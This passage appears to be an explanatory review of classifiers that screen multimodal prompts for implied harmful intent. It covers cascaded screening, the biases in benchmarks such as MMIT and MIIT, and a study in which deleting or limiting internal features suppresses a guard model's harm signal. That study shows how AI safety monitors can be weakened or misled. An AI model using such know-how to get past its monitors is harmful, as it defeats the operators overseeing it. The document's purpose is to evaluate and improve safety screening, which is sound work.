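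Low precision is less of a problem if flagged prompts go to a second check instead of being blocked. Suppose a second classifier examined the 585 prompts flagged in the example, caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. It would flag about 86 harmful prompts and 25 harmless ones, raising precision from 15.4% to about 78%. The 5% is probably optimistic, because the harmless prompts in this group are ones the first classifier already got wrong. The ten harmful prompts that the first classifier missed would still get through.

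*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses this design. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, so at most 5 exchanges in 10,000 were false alarms. The previous version flagged 0.38%.

The system's precision could still be low. If 1 exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at most 1 flag in 50 would be correct. But the system looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and wrongly stopping about 49 harmless exchanges in 100,000 may be acceptable to prevent such severe harm. It is less clear that a check for implied intent could wrongly stop so few. It would have to cover many more subjects, and harmless requests often look the same as harmful ones.

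### Tests that language models helped to write

Most of the MMIT pairs began as ideas from GPT-4o, one of the models that Cui and colleagues tested. GPT-4o proposed harmful scenarios, split each one between a text and a picture, checked whether each part looked safe, and revised any part that didn't. Near the end, the researchers gave GPT-4o each pair with its category of harm and had it explain the danger. If it described the pair as safe instead, a person revised the pair.

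These steps could bias the results in opposite directions. The final step favours pairs whose danger GPT-4o can explain, at least when told what to look for, so it should raise GPT-4o's score on harmful cases. The earlier step removes pairs in which GPT-4o flagged something suspicious in one part. That should lower the scores of classifiers that depend on such hints, especially if they detect the same ones as GPT-4o. OpenAI's omni-moderation is based on GPT-4o, so the screening may have removed many of the cases it was most likely to catch.

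In MMIT prompts, the text and the picture each look safe on their own. In real use, some harmful prompts that combine the two will contain a hint of their purpose in one part, so omni-moderation's recall of zero on MMIT prompts may exaggerate how much it misses. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o did far better on the same prompts.

The main bias in MIIT comes from its labels. MIIT accepted some labels because three models agreed on them, and it also tested those models, including GPT-5.4. A model that repeats its earlier judgment can't be wrong on any case labelled this way. If half of the test cases were labelled by agreement, GPT-5.4's overall accuracy of 84.7% would mean only about 69% on the other half. If all three models made the same mistake, a classifier that judged the case correctly would be marked wrong. The paper doesn't give the share of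 labels accepted by agreement, so the size of the bias is unknown.

Classifiers trained on the dataset, such as MiShield, may benefit from differences in where the harmful and harmless pictures came from. Image generators made most of the harmful sets, while at least some of the harmless ones appear to come from two existing collections of image puzzles, from which Lv and colleagues took and relabelled 640 sets. If the two groups differ in style, a classifier could learn to tell them apart by style instead of meaning.

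Human checking corrects some of these problems. For MMIT, one person reviewed each pair and a second person checked it. For MIIT, annotators judged each picture by itself before judging the set, and two people reviewed each case independently. Such checks can find wrong labels, parts that are openly harmful, and combinations that don't convey the intended danger.

Reviewers can't easily add kinds of harm that the language model never proposed, or give generated scenes the style of real posts. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their generated cases may not match real social media in style or intent. Reviewers can also introduce bias. The MMIT reviewers were the researchers and their colleagues, and each began with one or two known categories of risk. Someone who expects to find discrimination in a pair may recognize it more readily than a moderator without that expectation. For MIIT, the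 team revised or removed sets that remained ambiguous, which probably made the test easier than real moderation.

A better-built test is possible, at least for text. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a company that sells guards, compared 33 systems from 17 developers. For most of their 11 categories of harm, they wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model, then had the generated prompts paraphrased to remove traces of that model. Two of the researchers approved every prompt. A classifier would gain little by recognizing a single source. However, a Claude model helped select the generated prompts, and another Claude model is among the systems tested.

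The best guards and the best general-purpose models caught 93% to 96% of the harmful prompts in this test. These scores are little evidence of how well they detect implied intent, because Waibl and colleagues kept only prompts that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. This made the labels more reliable but left out the cases on which people disagree. About 79% of the prompts were harmful, so the test also doesn't measure performance when harmful prompts are rare.

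Researchers can also start from real conversations. *ToxicChat* (2023) did this and found that existing classifiers did poorly, in part because harm in users' friendly-looking questions was less explicit than in social media posts. Finding enough examples is difficult. If only one prompt in 10,000 has a certain kind of implied harm, people would have to read a million prompts to find about 100. Using a classifier to pick out likely cases would save work but would tend to leave out the ones that classifiers miss.

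### A correct label for the wrong reason

A classifier can label a text and picture correctly without relating them. Suppose every note in a test that mentions an allergy is harmful, because its picture shows the food the guest can't eat. A classifier could get a perfect score by flagging the word "allergy" and ignoring the pictures. The same classifier would fail in a real kitchen, where most allergy notes are there to protect someone.

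Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, argue that tests should therefore measure more than correct labels. They propose three additions:

1. Remove the picture, then the text, and measure whether the model's internal signal for combined harm disappears.
2. Change the internal features that seem to carry the signal, by increasing amounts, and record how the signal responds.
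3. Make the same changes with harmless prompts and record whether the model still treats them as harmless.

These tests covered LlavaGuard, a guard model, and Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model. Small classifiers used each model's internal vectors to sort pairs into harmless, openly harmful and harmful only by implication. The classifier for Qwen3.5 was right 88.2% of the time on groups of examples held out from training, but it barely relied on the picture. When pairs were harmful only by implication, it gave that label an average probability of 0.812 with the picture and 0.824 without it.

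To isolate the effect of the combination, Park and colleagues calculated

r = h(pair) − h(picture alone) − h(text alone) + m

where each h is the model's internal vector for that input and m is the average vector for harmless pairs. If the vector for a pair were simply a text part plus a picture part, the subtraction would cancel both, and r would be the same for every prompt. This is the same kind of sum that can't solve the problem of the two allergies and two foods. Any differences in r must therefore come from how the model combines the text and the picture.

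| Model and vector | Correct on held-out groups | Probability of implied harm, pair | Same, text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, ordinary vector | 88.2% | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3.5, combination only (r) | 64.2% | 0.691 | 0.716 |
| LlavaGuard, combination only (r) | 98.4% | 0.862 | 0.017 |

LlavaGuard clearly has a signal that depends on the combination, but a test of its ordinary vector would have missed it. A classifier trained on that vector was right on only 33.4% of held-out groups. Qwen3.5 scored far higher on the same test.

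The dataset may partly explain Qwen3.5's result. With the ordinary vectors, the text alone produced a high probability of implied harm in both models, 0.824 for Qwen3.5 and 0.870 for LlavaGuard. This suggests that the wording of the test often revealed the answer. If so, the picture would add little, and the experiment doesn't show that a model couldn't use it.

For the other two tests, the researchers split the internal vectors into thousands of features. Deleting 5% of the features they had linked to combined harm in LlavaGuard reduced the signal from 87.3% to zero. Limiting four to eight features also suppressed the signal and left harmless prompts almost unaffected, but limiting only one made harmless prompts register as openly harmful. For Qwen3.5, they found no setting that reliably suppressed the signal without disturbing harmless prompts.

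The researchers could control the signal much better than they could control the model's answers. With a related change to LlavaGuard, the share of unsafe answers to 200 safe-looking pairs fell from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one AI judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. The researchers suggest that the model can compensate for a change in one layer as it generates an answer.

A filter that gives the right label for the wrong reason still works as long as new prompts resemble the test, but the operator usually can't know in advance when prompts will stop resembling it. The proposed tests need access to a model's internal vectors, which customers of a closed service don't have. Park and colleagues accept this limit and address their proposal mainly to developers and to auditors with that access.

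Anyone can run a simpler version of this test from outside by submitting the text alone, the picture alone and both together, then swapping in a different picture. If a classifier flags the note about the peanut allergy next to a picture of peanuts, it should pass the same note next to a picture of cheese. *Hateful Memes* tests this with matched harmless memes, and a service could do the same with a few hundred pairs from its own traffic.
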